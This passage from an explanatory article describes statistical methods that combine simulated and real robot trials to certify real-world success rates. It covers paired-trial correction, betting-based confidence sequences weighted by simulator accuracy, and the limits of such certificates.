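| Real cart hits the barrier | 6 | 4 |

The real cart succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the simulated one in 95, so the correction is −5 percentage points. In 10,000 further simulations, with dampness drawn from the same distribution, the simulated cart succeeds 93% of the time. The estimate for the real cart is therefore 93 − 5 = 88%. This is lower than the 90% observed because, according to the simulator, the floors in the real runs were slightly easier than usual.

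The estimate is also more precise. By the usual large-sample formula, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 5.9 points with the real runs alone and 5.1 points with the simulations. Without the simulator, the engineer would need about 133 real runs for the same precision, so the simulations reduce the number of real runs needed by about a quarter. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the seven pairs with different outcomes, and more simulations would not reduce that part.

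Badithela and colleagues use intervals that are valid for small samples. They tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, and they measured how well it handled other objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 additional simulations, the average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, on a score from 0 to 1. By their measure, this reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%, and by just over 20% for a more general policy, π₀.

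The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the method helps only when their correlation is above 0.5. The correlation was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π₀. On an easier set of starting positions, the correlation for π₀ was about −0.05, and the simulations did not narrow the interval. To improve the match, the researchers used the same random seed on both sides and averaged 20 simulations with slightly different starting positions for each real trial.

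A simulator can be useful here without conforming to the real system. If the simulated cart always stopped exactly 1 metre further from the barrier than the real one, it would fail a conformance test with a tolerance of half a metre. But the correction would be the same for every pair of simulated and real runs, so a few real runs would be enough to learn it.

The guarantee requires the extra simulations to use conditions from the same distribution as the real trials. In the robot experiments, the extra objects came from online collections and not from the 120 real ones, because no large set of real objects with matching digital models exists. The researchers removed objects of unsuitable types, but the rest may still have been easier or harder to grasp than the real ones. If the extra objects raised the average simulated score by 5 points, the estimate for the real robot would be 5 points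 too high, and more simulations would not correct it.

### Simulators that only choose the bets

Chen and Weng's method keeps its guarantee however poor the simulators are, because it uses simulated results only to set the stakes in a betting test of the kind described earlier. Only real outcomes count as evidence and change the gambler's wealth. Each simulator predicts an average score and a variance. Before each real run, the algorithm averages these predictions, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier real outcomes well.

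For a candidate value μ of the real average, the stake is

λ = κ(m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²)

where m and v are the weighted average and variance, and κ is a number up to 1 that makes the bets more or less aggressive. (This μ is a success rate and not the friction coefficient.) The algorithm also limits the stake so that the wealth always stays positive.

Suppose the engineer again wants to reject a success rate of 0.90, and one simulator predicts 0.98. The outcome is yes or no, so its variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. With κ = 0.25, the stake is 0.77, so a success multiplies the wealth by 1.077 and a failure by 0.31. The wealth reaches 20 after 41 successes in a row, compared with 62 at the stake of 0.5 used earlier.

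Suppose the only simulator wrongly predicts a success rate of 0.80. The stake becomes −0.15, a bet that the cart will fail. Each success then reduces the wealth by about 1.5%, so the engineer cannot reject 0.90 however often the cart stops in time. The bad simulator makes the test useless for this purpose, but the chance of a wrong rejection is still at most 5%.

With both simulators in the collection, weight would quickly shift to the better one. If they start with equal weights and the algorithm's learning rate is 1, a single success raises the weight of the 0.98 simulator to about 76%. A single failure has a much larger effect, because the algorithm scores predictions with a bell curve, on which a failure lies 7 standard deviations from 0.98. It takes about 18 successes to offset one failure, so a simulator that correctly predicts rare failures can lose nearly all its weight when one occurs.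 This problem affects the width of the certificate but not its validity, and a lower learning rate reduces it.

Placing such bets against every possible average produces a confidence sequence, which serves as the certificate. Chen and Weng compared these certificates with those from nine other methods, using artificial data and three robots. A humanoid followed movement commands, a wheeled robot did a task that stood in for inserting a peg into a hole, and a pendulum struck a four-legged robot to test its balance.

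| Real runs | Average reduction in the certificate's width |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 10% ± 3% |
| Up to 30 | 32.26% ± 8% |
| Up to 50 | 37.3% ± 12% |
| All sample sizes | 51.6% ± 16% |

The nine methods exclude SureSim, which was applicable only to the humanoid, and the t-test and z-test, which lack the required guarantee. With a deliberately biased collection of seven simulators, the average reduction was 22.9% ± 60%, a spread that includes cases where the certificate became wider.

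These figures are weak evidence about the value of realistic simulation. For the wheeled and four-legged robots, the researchers replayed recorded test results and had no simulator, so they used collections of made-up probability distributions, sometimes hundreds of them. A broad set of guesses about the average and variance was enough to choose good stakes. For the humanoid, three variants of a physics simulator performed about as well as much larger collections of made-up distributions, and narrowed the certificate faster at first.

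Even perfect stakes could not extract more information than the real outcomes contain. SureSim can gain additional information from simulations, because each one predicts the outcome under a particular condition, but it needs pairs of real and simulated trials run under the same conditions. Chen and Weng point out that such matching may be impractical for some robots.

| Method | Role of the simulator | Effect of a poor simulator |
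|---|---|---|
| Vincent and colleagues | Provides all the runs, with an assumed limit on its error | The bound may be false |
| Badithela and colleagues | Predicts the outcome under untested conditions | The interval stays valid but may not narrow |
| Chen and Weng | Determines the stakes | The interval stays valid but may be wide |

### What a performance certificate leaves out

A certificate of real performance applies only to the policy that produced the real runs, so the developer has to start the real runs again after each change of policy. Neither SureSim nor the betting method could have revealed the staircase behind the delivery robot's door. Each certificate also covers only the average of one chosen score. An engineer who later wants to know how often the load topples needs a new analysis, with its own share of the permitted error, of recordings that show whether the load toppled.

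Estimating the rate of rare failures also still takes many real runs, because the betting method counts only those. An interval of width 0.16 after 60 trials can help a developer choose between robot policies for a kitchen, but it is far too wide to show that an automated car is safe.

A certificate for a world model would make repeated real tests unnecessary if it covered future policies. The cart's certificate covers only one policy, because all 700 of its runs used that policy. About 100 direct runs would estimate that policy's success rate to within 10 percentage points. The other 600 extend the result to every stopping distance and increase the confidence, but they guarantee nothing about a new policy.
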